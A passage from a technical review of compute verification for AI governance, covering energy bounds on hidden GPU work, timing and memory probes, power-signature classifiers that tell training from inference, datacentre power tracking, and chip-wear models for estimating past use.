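The bound may be too pessimistic because it combines the worst value of every range, and a real run may not be able to reach them all at once. To find out how much hidden work a real machine could do within the bound, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without failing the energy test. The declared work in that pair took up 21.6% of capacity, and the formula allows hidden work of 0.72 of capacity at that level. On this chip, the most hidden work that could escape a power meter and a format check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's capacity.

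### What else the verifier would need to know

Knowing more about the declared work would shrink s, and knowing more about the overhead would shrink b. Any evidence that hidden operations take a lot of energy or time would shrink both. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far the bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | s | b | β |
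|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 2.14 | 0.26 | 1.16 |
| What the declared work cost, from re-execution | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| That the chip was loaded and working throughout | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.059 |

β falls to 0.34 when the verifier re-runs the declared work and measures the energy it takes. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues found that the ranges of energy per operation for three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and they assume a remaining gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They suggest a gap of 0.2 picojoules for a verifier using another manufacturer's chips, which would raise β to about 0.54.

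Re-execution also requires the verifier to know the operator's clock speed. Voltage depends on clock speed, and varying the voltage within 10% of its usual value can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays close to 1, and re-execution adds almost nothing to the format check. Kimpson and colleagues identify three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could supply trustworthy readings, the site could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the frequency. No verifier can deploy any of these today, so the last three rows of the table describe what a verifier might achieve in future.

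The next reduction depends on what the hidden work is. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless to anyone hiding a computation. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most language models. They took one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Two versions of the layer used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, about five to six times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy would allow far fewer operations. However, two versions of one layer do not establish the minimum energy per operation for all useful work, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that they do.

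The last step assumes that a chip working throughout cannot have the same overhead as a cold one, which narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead then accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trusted direct measurement of overhead would halve the bound to 0.030.

Even small hidden fractions add up across many chips. One A100 running at full speed for a year can perform about 9.8 × 10^21 operations in 16-bit format. If β were 0.059 for every chip, about 17,000 chips could together hide 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, in a year. If β were 1.16, fewer than 900 chips would be enough.

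That multiplication is a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of the bound for a whole facility. An operator with many chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them, and the chips share cooling and power equipment. The numbers also come from a single GPU model. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure. A meter on the power feed would have its own calibration error and include power lost in conversion and cooling, which would widen the overhead range. The true range of energy use may also be wider, because the tests could not vary the chip's clock speed.

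### Estimating the size of honest training runs

Estimates are much more accurate when the operator cooperates, because the energy per operation varies less and the verifier may know why it varies. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line for each GPU to predict power from the rate of useful computation. The average error was about 10%, and it fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size.

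These figures are errors in predicting power. The errors are proportionally larger when a verifier uses such a line in reverse, to estimate computation from power. On the A100, each additional percentage point of peak arithmetic speed added 4.49 watts. A 10% error on a reading of 307 watts is about 31 watts, which corresponds to seven percentage points of peak speed. The chip reached 28% of peak with large batches, so the estimate of computation there would be wrong by about a quarter.

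Small experiments have tested estimates of computation from measured energy use. The estimator takes the energy used above the idle level, subtracts fitted allowances for overhead and for moving data, and divides the rest by a fitted energy per operation. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia, the inputs were power and memory activity. The average error was 4.5% across 21 sample training jobs, each estimated only when it was left out of the fitting. But of 200 splits of the jobs into fitting and test sets, 59% had at least one estimate that was off by more than 10%.

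A larger test ran 88 kinds of training job on two V100s, which are older data-centre chips. It added a third signal, traffic over the interconnect, which is the fast link between the two chips.

| Estimator on the two V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and interconnect traffic, with a linear formula | 15.1% |
| Power alone, with a linear formula | 12.9% |
| All three signals and the job's duration, with a small neural network | 10.4% |

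The extra signals made the linear formula less accurate. That is encouraging for off-chip sensors, since a power meter is easier to install than a tap on the link between chips. But both experiments used readings from the boards themselves. Both also used only jobs that kept the chips active at least 80% of the time, and kept the number format fixed, which removed the largest factor that Kimpson and colleagues found.

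The V100 experiment also included deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. A 41% underestimate would make a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations appear to be about 9.4 × 10^24, just below the European threshold.

Counters inside the chip can measure arithmetic without inferring it from energy use. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own machines. The method multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. The result approximates the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chip achieves, whatever the number format. In controlled matrix multiplications, nearly all the estimates were within two percentage points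 of the true value after a correction for padding, the extra arithmetic a chip does when a matrix does not fit its standard block size.

Pedersen and colleagues then compared the counters with the figures that training software had reported for 608 real jobs. The correlation was only 0.53, but part of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. In one group of jobs, the software overstated the number of operations about threefold because its formula did not suit the model's design. For one of these jobs, the software reported 54% of peak speed when the counters indicated 26%. Leaving out 82 jobs with known counting errors raised the correlation to 0.78.

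An operator can therefore report a badly wrong operation count in good faith. Counters could expose such errors, but a dishonest operator could falsify their readings, as with any telemetry.

### Timing and memory probes

A verifier can give a chip a task and time the answer instead of waiting to see how much power the chip draws. If the answer is slow even though the chip should have enough spare capacity to answer quickly, something else may be using that capacity. A quick answer suggests that the capacity was free at that moment, since the chip had to use it for the task.

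Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four such probes for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. Three of them time calculations, each on a different part of the chip.

The first is a puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining. The chip tries inputs until a hash function gives a result below a set target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p attempts on average. The verifier can check the solution with one calculation. The second is a chain of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot shorten it. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

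Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzle on an Nvidia T4, a smaller data-centre chip, first alone and then alongside language models generating text. A model using about 2 GB of memory slowed the answers moderately, and one using about 9 GB slowed them more. The matrix task on an H100 showed the same pattern.

The time needed to solve a puzzle depends on luck and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After 100 puzzles, the average time is uncertain by about 10%, and reducing that to 1% takes 10,000 puzzles. A small hidden job could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The chained calculations vary much less in duration, so they need fewer repetitions.

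A slow answer to a probe shows that the chip is busy, but not whether the operator declared the work. The probes are therefore easiest to interpret on a chip that the log lists as idle. On a chip with declared work, the verifier would first have to know how much that work should slow the answers.

The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then sends questions at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. The chip must read through the data to answer each one, which takes longer if the data has moved to the host computer's main memory. With a 60 GB block on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, enough to distinguish the two cases easily. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip, the model pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory, which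 noticeably delayed the answers.

This probe limits how much memory the hidden job can use, rather than how many operations it can perform. An H100 commonly has 80 GB of memory, so a 60 GB block leaves about 20 GB free. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB for its weights in 16-bit format, so it could remain in memory beside the block.

These checks would also burden honest operators. In ten-minute comparisons, the continuous timing tasks used more power and slowed the language models running on the chip. The memory probe had almost no effect on speed, but it took up memory that the operator might need for declared work, which is another reason to use it mainly on chips that are supposed to be idle.

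Kimpson and colleagues point out that such probes run on the operator's untrusted hardware. Monfared and colleagues designed their tasks to be inefficient on other types of processor, so that an operator would gain little by sending them elsewhere. They also propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic, but it identifies only the GPU model. A correct, on-time answer may therefore have come from another GPU of the same model.

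Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indicators of use rather than proof. They set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and report no false-alarm or detection rates, so a verifier could not yet say how often an idle chip would fail the test.

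## Telling training from other work by its electrical signature

Moment-to-moment changes in electrical current may let a verifier tell whether a chip was training, even if the verifier cannot measure how much the chip computed.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. Each repetition runs a forward pass and a backward pass on a new batch of text, and then an algorithm called the optimizer updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

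The steps of training load a chip differently. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of Nvidia chips every tenth of a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model, and 405 runs of inference. In the fine-tuning recordings, the forward pass is a short burst of high power, while the backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more. The backward pass takes longer because the chip typically has to calculate two gradients for each layer, one for its inputs and one for its weights. Power also drops at regular intervals when the software pauses to save a copy of the model.

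Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update is the most recognisable step of training. It moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so they expect memory speed to limit how fast it runs. Their probe, which does not respond to steady current, picked up less fluctuation in the current during the update than during the forward and backward passes.

A repeating power pattern is not enough to identify training, because inference can produce one too. When a chatbot receives a request, the model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then generates the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). Prefill draws a lot of power because it keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode draws less because it spends more time waiting for memory. Wang and colleagues found that if a server always has the same number of requests in progress, the requests tend to start and finish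 together. Power then rises and falls with each new group, with a period close to the average time a request takes.

Training on many chips adds a larger and slower pattern to the power draw. Each chip processes its own share of the batch, and then all the chips exchange gradients before any can update its weights. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so power falls across the whole cluster at once. In Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), the high-power computing phase fills 55% to 80% of each cycle. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth such swings, the power draw of large clusters of modern chips may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second.

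Measurements on real machines show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes recordings of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the power of all eight drops together at regular intervals. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), the power swings during fine-tuning of another 70-billion-parameter model became more pronounced as more servers joined the job. The cycle almost disappears on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, it changed a draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%.

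Power draw during training often rises and falls about once a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings with periods from one second to a few tens of seconds. A detector designed for a one-second cycle may miss a training run with a longer cycle.

### Nine readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the slow readings that chips already report are enough to recognise training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Once a second they recorded how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Of the jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video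 processing and cryptocurrency mining.

How hard a chip is working does not reliably show whether it is training. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training jobs on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range they had found for training. They therefore looked at how the readings change over time.

Their software cuts each recording into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and calculates 166 statistics for each window. These include the average power, how much it varies, and how closely the readings resemble those from a few seconds earlier. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classifies the window. In the version they propose for actual use, one forest separates AI from other work, and another separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and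 memory use, so it cannot simply learn how much power training draws on a particular chip.

One reading a second is too slow to follow the passes within a short training step, or even a cycle that repeats every second. The classifier has to rely on slower patterns, such as how memory fills as a job starts and how steadily the chip stays busy afterwards.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of the others. These figures cover the whole collection, including 421 runs in which the training was disguised. On new runs of undisguised jobs, the classifier made no errors when it had learned from the same GPU models. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari left each kind of job in turn out of the learning data and tested the classifier on it. Its average accuracy was 97.6%.

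A verifier will also encounter chips it has never studied. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was above 99%. Training on only one model was much less reliable. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip scored above 90% on other data-centre chips, but one trained on a consumer chip often scored below 50% on them, which is worse than chance. A verifier therefore needs recordings from a variety of chips, preferably ones similar to those it will inspect.

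Rahman and Tajdari also checked the chip's power readings against a smart plug that measured the whole desktop computer's draw. During ordinary jobs, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The built-in meter was therefore roughly accurate on a machine nobody had tampered with.

Each job used at most eight chips in one server, which is small by the standards of a modern AI company. The collection also included no inference for many simultaneous users, which is the work an operator is most likely to declare, so the 3.1% false-alarm rate could be quite different on a busy chatbot service.

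### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses the changing magnetic field around a cable. They clamped it around the auxiliary power supply of a single H200 and took about 10 million readings a second.

They collected 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings cover 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. Each model was recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training:

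- full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights
- gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each update.

That makes 680 recordings. The other 250 come from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data and leaving the chip idle.

The classifier is again a pair of random forests. It uses 30 features, most of which describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. To test it on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp repeatedly held back all the recordings of some models, fitted the forests to the rest, and classified the held-back recordings. The classifier sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

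A much cheaper instrument might do nearly as well. Keeping only one reading in every 256, or about 38,000 a second, still gave 94.6% accuracy. Almost all the signal's power lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the differences between the training phases are clearest below 200 cycles.

For each model, training and inference used the same batch size and text length wherever possible, so the classifier could not tell them apart by job size. However, the inference consisted only of forward passes like those in prefill. It did not include decode, the stage that generates text and takes up much of a real chatbot's time.

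Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, the most recognisable part of the pattern. In a larger run, updates may be less frequent. If one comes only every ten seconds, about half of all five-second windows will not contain one, so a verifier would have to record for longer or recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone.

Kimpson later used the same method, fitting the forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applying them to his own recordings of a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. The forests flagged all of the undisguised training, none of the decode and 2.4% of the prefill. Adding examples of disguised training to the fitting data made them wrongly flag all of the prefill. The comparison with the original results is inexact, because Kimpson's version reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings,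 but it shows how much a false-alarm rate can depend on which honest jobs the classifier was fitted to.

### How the signature check works

Kimpson's own method, the signature check, learns only from recordings of declared work. His current recordings from one H200 cover 62 runs and total 23.4 hours. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

The software describes each five-second window with 25 features, similar to those Gargiulo and Kulp used. It then learns what declared work looks like from 680 windows recorded over several days: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idling.

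The learning method is an isolation forest, which splits the windows at random values of randomly chosen features until each window is separated from the others. An unusual window takes fewer cuts to separate than a typical one, which has many close neighbours. The software repeats the process with 500 different sets of cuts and gives a new window a high score if it takes few cuts to separate.

The threshold is 0.629, the score that only 5% of another 340 windows of declared work exceeded. These windows, half decode and half idling, came from a day whose recordings were not used to fit the forest. Separate recordings are necessary because the forest might score the windows it was fitted to as more typical than fresh recordings of the same work. The two sets of recordings together make up the reference.

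The check flagged every window of undisguised training in the development recordings. On the test day, its false-alarm rates were 0.6% for decode and 0.1% for idling. Both were far below 5%, partly because idling had scored unusually high on the calibration day, which raised the threshold.

The 0.6% is two of 340 windows, each at the very start of a recording. In continuous monitoring, the one false alarm in 8.8 hours came while the chip was idle. There were none during decode, but the test included less than half an hour of decode, so the true rate there could be as high as about six alarms an hour. Kimpson had no prefill recordings from the test day, so nobody knows how often the check would flag fresh prefill.

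The score ranges also overlap slightly. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Non-AI work scored high because the operator had not declared it, so an alarm means that the work differed from the declaration, not necessarily that it was training.

A reference has to cover normal variation from day to day. Kimpson built some small references from ten windows each, all recorded within about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, these references flagged 29% of decode windows recorded on other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The full reference flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows recorded over several days (0.6%), although some of those windows were used to build it. The small references were tested with a different flagging rule, so the 29% is not directly comparable with the 0.6%. Still,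 a verifier who visits once and records for a few minutes should expect false alarms on other days.

The reference must also include every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out, the check flagged all of it, even though it came from the same model on the same chip. When he included it, one forest recognised all three kinds of work. A company that serves dozens of models to users with varied requests would have to declare and record much more than this, and Kimpson did not test how well the check works with a longer list. The verifier must supervise the recording, because training slipped into the reference can stop the check from detecting training.

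Kimpson compared the signature check with a classifier that learned from labelled examples of training on the same chip. On the test day, the classifier flagged 1.5% of the decode windows (about five), and the signature check flagged 0.6% (about two). These counts are too small to show which method raises fewer false alarms.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses training as the reference. On a single GPU, the researchers fitted a detector only to power readings from training Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, looked close to this reference. Readings from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, looked further away. Readings from training BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, were near the boundary.

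Such a detector could help confirm an operator's claim that a chip was training a language model. It would be less suitable for finding every kind of training, since training ResNet-50 produced a different electrical signature. Before choosing the reference, a verifier would have to decide which kinds of training the rule covers.

### Following a drifting cycle in a building's power

A meter on a building's supply records the combined power draw of all the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore look for the one pattern that many chips produce together, the cycle of computing and communicating.

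If the cycle repeated at a constant rate, it would appear as a sharp peak in the power spectrum, a graph of how strongly the power varies at each frequency. But real runs speed up and slow down. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The peak then spreads across neighbouring frequencies, and a test for a single sharp peak may miss the cycle.

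Their detector, called a Viterbi tracker, follows the peak as it moves. It borrows a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow faint, wandering tones. The tracker works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates the spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, divided into 23 narrow frequency bands.
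3. It gives each band a brightness, which is the logarithm of its power divided by the median power of the bands in that frame. A band at the median scores 0, and one with 2.7 times the median power scores 1.
4. It finds the path through the frames that collects the most brightness, with a penalty of one point for each band the path moves between one frame and the next.

The final score is therefore:

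score = (total brightness along the best path − total number of bands moved) / number of frames

A real training cycle stays bright from frame to frame and moves gradually between bands, so a path can follow it with few penalties. Random fluctuations may be just as bright in any one frame, but they jump around, so a path that follows them loses points. The tracker does not have to try all 23^36 possible paths, because for each band it can keep only the best path that has reached it so far.

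To set the threshold, Kimpson, Baker and Graham scored data centres whose main job was inference and chose the level that only 1% exceeded, which was about 0.91. An inference recording they show as an example scored 0.73.

All the data in these tests are simulated. The training data come from Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements. For inference, Kimpson, Baker and Graham built their own model from what engineers know about how chatbot servers schedule requests, but they have not checked it against measured power. Each simulated data centre has one main job that takes 90% of the peak power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. The tracker has to classify the main job as training or inference.

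In 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected every training run when the cycle was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when the drift was extreme. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs, but only 59% when the frequency typically strayed by 0.1 cycles a second and 23% when it strayed by 0.4.

The tracker does not need an expensive meter, because two readings a second are enough if each reading averages the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection by a similar amount, even at 20 readings a second. If the cycle takes one second, each average covers one complete rise and fall, which cancel out. Many commercial meters filter out fast changes before taking a reading, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

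A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest data centre, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many recordings before acting. The rate also depends on a model of inference in which power fluctuates strongly but has no regular cycle, and Wang and colleagues measured inference with a regular cycle. If a server handled requests in groups that each took about a second, its cycle would fall within the tracker's range. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give similar examples, including servers that only do prefill and companies that process large batches of requests offline. The power controller on their A100 also produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied.

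Some honest training would be hard to detect for other reasons. A ten-second training cycle repeats 0.1 times a second, which is below the lowest frequency the tracker searches. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames. Data-centre companies may also smooth out the power swings because they can disturb the electricity grid. Batteries that charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing could flatten the power at the building's meter. A meter between the batteries and the chips would still record the swings.

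### From a single chip to a data centre

The five studies answer different parts of the problem, and their headline figures measure different things.

| Study | Signal | Hardware | Unfamiliar hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Nine GPU models, with up to eight chips in one server | Above 99% accuracy on a GPU model left out of the learning data | 98.2% of windows correct, with disguised runs included |
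| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | Not tested | 97% of recordings correct on unfamiliar language models |
| Kimpson | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | Not needed if the verifier records the reference on the same chip | False alarms on 0.6% of decode and 0.1% of idle windows |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Built-in power readings | One GPU | Not tested | Qwen training resembles Llama training more than inference does |
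| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | One meter for the whole building | Simulated data centre | Not tested on any real building | At least 96% of training runs detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |

The evidence is strongest for a single chip. Measurements with two kinds of instrument show that undisguised training looks different from inference, and the built-in readings show that this difference carries over to other Nvidia chips. Nobody has shown that it carries over when measured with a current probe. Gargiulo and Kulp find the results from built-in readings encouraging, but a probe picks up much faster changes, which might differ more from one chip to another. None of the measurements covers chips from other manufacturers, such as Google or Huawei.

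The choice between a classifier and a signature check depends on the verifier's access to the operator's machines. A verifier that can supervise them for several days can record a reference signature. One that first sees them after the agreement has started will probably have to rely on a classifier trained on data from other chips.

The largest gap is between eight chips and a whole building. Training on thousands of chips should be easier to see in some ways, because their power draw rises and falls together, but a building's meter also records everything else that uses power there. Power-grid researchers have published recordings from real data centres. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) shows three patterns during AI training: brief dips in power each time the chips exchange data, bursts of computing that alternate with short idle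 periods, and a sustained square wave. All three look broadly like the cycle in the simulation, but a handful of training examples are not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Researchers would also need many hours of power readings from large data centres running only inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

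## What models of chip degradation allow one to infer

Wear may be the only physical evidence of how much a chip ran before anyone monitored it. To estimate past use from wear, a verifier needs a degradation model, an equation that links stresses such as heat, voltage and current to the damage they cause. Reliability engineers have used such equations for decades to predict how long chips will last.

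### Five ways in which a chip wears out

A transistor is a switch controlled by the voltage on an electrode called the gate. A very thin insulating layer separates the gate from a channel in the silicon. Current flows through the channel once the gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Some kinds of wear raise that threshold, which makes the transistor switch more slowly at the same supply voltage.

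Bias temperature instability (BTI) raises the threshold while a transistor is held on, especially when it is hot. In the usual explanation, the electric field breaks bonds between silicon and hydrogen atoms at the edge of the insulating layer, and charge becomes trapped there and in the layer itself. The trapped charge opposes the gate voltage. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, a review of chip ageing, give this equation for the shift under constant stress:

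ΔV = B × V_G^Γ × exp(−E_a/kT) × t^n

ΔV is the shift in threshold voltage, V_G is the gate voltage, and t is the time under stress. B depends on the manufacturing process, and Γ sets how strongly voltage affects ageing. T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy E_a, in eV, sets how strongly temperature affects ageing. The time exponent n is well below 1, so the shift grows quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

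Hot-carrier injection does its damage while a transistor is switching. Charges accelerate as they cross the channel, and a few gain enough energy to enter the insulating layer or damage its edge. Blish and Durrant (2000), in *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a review for the industry consortium International SEMATECH, describe the gradual change as Δp = A × t^n, where p is a property such as the threshold voltage and A depends on the material. They give the time to failure, TF, as:

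TF = B × I_sub^(−N) × exp(E_a/kT)

I_sub is a small current into the body of the chip, which rises with the number of energetic charges. N is typically 3, and B is a scale factor. Unusually, E_a is negative here, between −0.1 and −0.2 eV, so transistors wear faster when cold. This may no longer hold, because *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-heating worsens hot-carrier damage in modern three-dimensional transistors. A verifier who applied the negative value to a new chip could correct for temperature in the wrong direction.

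The insulating layer can also fail outright, through time-dependent dielectric breakdown. A strong electric field creates defects in the layer until they join up into a conducting path. Current leaking through the path heats it, which creates more defects and eventually destroys the transistor. One widely used equation, the E-model, is:

TF = A₀ × exp(−γE_ox) × exp(E_a/kT)

E_ox is the electric field across the layer, γ is the sensitivity to that field, and A₀ is a scale factor. Blish and Durrant recommended the model only for silicon dioxide layers thicker than about 4 nanometres. Babu and colleagues note that engineers often replace the exponential with a power law in voltage for thinner layers.

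Electromigration damages the metal wires between transistors. Moving electrons push metal atoms along the wire, leaving gaps that can break it and lumps that can touch a neighbouring wire. Black's equation gives the mean time to failure:

MTTF = (A/J^n) × exp(E_a/kT)

J is the current density (the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), and A depends on the metal and the wire's dimensions. The exponent n now applies to current rather than time. For copper, Babu and colleagues put n at 1 to 2 and E_a at 0.8 to 1.2 eV. Below a critical current density, a short wire may never fail this way.

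Heating and cooling cause fatigue, mostly in the package around the chip. The materials expand by different amounts, and the repeated strain can crack solder joints or lift wires off their pads. The Coffin-Manson equation, in the form that engineers use for temperature, counts cycles instead of hours:

N_f = C₀ × (ΔT − ΔT₀)^(−q)

N_f is the number of cycles to failure, ΔT is the temperature swing in each cycle, ΔT₀ is the part of the swing that does no lasting damage, and C₀ is a material constant. Blish and Durrant put the exponent q at 1 to 3 for solder and other soft metals, and at 6 to 9 for brittle materials. If q is 2 and ΔT₀ is negligible, one swing of 60 °C does as much damage as nine swings of 20 °C. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a weakened joint how many times the chip warmed up.

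The equations for BTI and hot carriers describe gradual changes that an inspector could measure on a working chip, while the other three predict when something will break. Babu and colleagues put the steep rise in failures at seven to ten years of operation, so most chips an inspector examines will not have reached it. Breakdown and electromigration can slow a chip before it fails, but so can BTI and hot carriers, and a speed test measures the combined effect of all four.

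### What engineers use the equations for

Manufacturers cannot wait years to see how long a new chip lasts, so engineers run samples at high temperature and voltage and calculate from the results how long the chips would last in normal use. JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), a reference work from the chip industry's standards body, lists activation energies and acceleration factors for this calculation.

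An acceleration factor states how many times faster a chip wears under one set of conditions than under another. For temperature alone it is:

AF = exp[(E_a/k) × (1/T_cool − 1/T_hot)]

Blish and Durrant give an example comparing electromigration in a laptop chip at 80 °C and an office computer's chip at 50 °C. The laptop chip also carries 25% more current for the same cross-section. With their constants, the extra current speeds up the wear by a factor of about 1.6 and the extra heat by about 11.5. The combined factor is about 18, which they round down to 15. Laboratory tests can speed up wear far more. In their example for the insulating layer, a test at 300 °C with twice the normal electric field speeds up breakdown by a factor of 20 billion, so one second of testing corresponds to more than 600 years in an office.

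These forecasts apply to populations of chips. In another of Blish and Durrant's examples, half the chips fail within 100 years, 16% within 50 and about 0.1% within 12.5. The same distribution implies that 16% last more than 200 years. A manufacturer can use those percentages to plan warranties without knowing which chips will fail early.

Forecasts of chip failure can be badly wrong if engineers misjudge which mechanism causes the failures. White (2010) shows why in *Scaled CMOS Technology Reliability Users Guide*, written for NASA. Suppose that in normal use, half of all failures come from a mechanism that responds only to heat and half from one that responds only to voltage. If a test speeds up the heat-driven mechanism 100 times and the voltage-driven one 10 times, failures overall become 55 times as frequent, but the usual industry formula multiplies the two factors and gives 1,000.

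A chip designer can allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst. *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning* (2022) describes designers who assume constant stress, although the supply voltage changes with the workload. This overestimates ageing, and the resulting safety margin reduces the chip's speed, but the chip still lasts. A verifier who made the same assumption would underestimate past use, because they would attribute too much wear to each hour.

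### From wear back to hours of use

Engineers use degradation models to forecast the wear in a large number of chips from a known temperature, voltage and time. A verifier checking a log has to work backwards from one chip's wear to its history, and a single measurement cannot determine temperature, voltage and time together.

Temperature alone leaves a wide range of possible histories. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the formula for the acceleration factor gives:

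exp[(0.7/0.0000862) × (1/328 − 1/358)] ≈ 8

A chip therefore wears about eight times as fast at 85 °C (358 kelvins) as at 55 °C (328 kelvins), so one year at the higher temperature can cause as much wear as about eight years at the lower one.

Published measurements support the choice of 0.7 eV. *Reliable time exponents for long term prediction of negative bias temperature instability by extrapolation* (Gao, Manut and colleagues, 2017) derives the same value for the lasting part of BTI. This value describes how temperature affects the time needed to reach a given shift. The paper also gives a value of 0.14 eV for how temperature affects the size of the shift after a fixed time. After equal periods, the shift at 85 °C would be only about 1.5 times the shift at 55 °C, but the cooler chip would need eight times as long to reach the same shift as the hotter one.

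White cites other measurements of the activation energy for BTI, which range from 0.18 to 0.84 eV. With those values, the same formula gives a factor of 1.7 to 12 between 55 °C and 85 °C. Some of the spread may come from mixing up the two definitions, a mistake that anyone who takes a constant from a table could also make.

The time exponent magnifies small errors in measuring the wear. If the shift grows as t^(1/6), the time grows as the sixth power of the shift. A reading that is 10% too high then gives 1.1^6 = 1.77 times the true number of hours, an error of 77%. A reading that is 10% too low gives 47% too few hours. Published exponents vary, but most of them lead to large errors:

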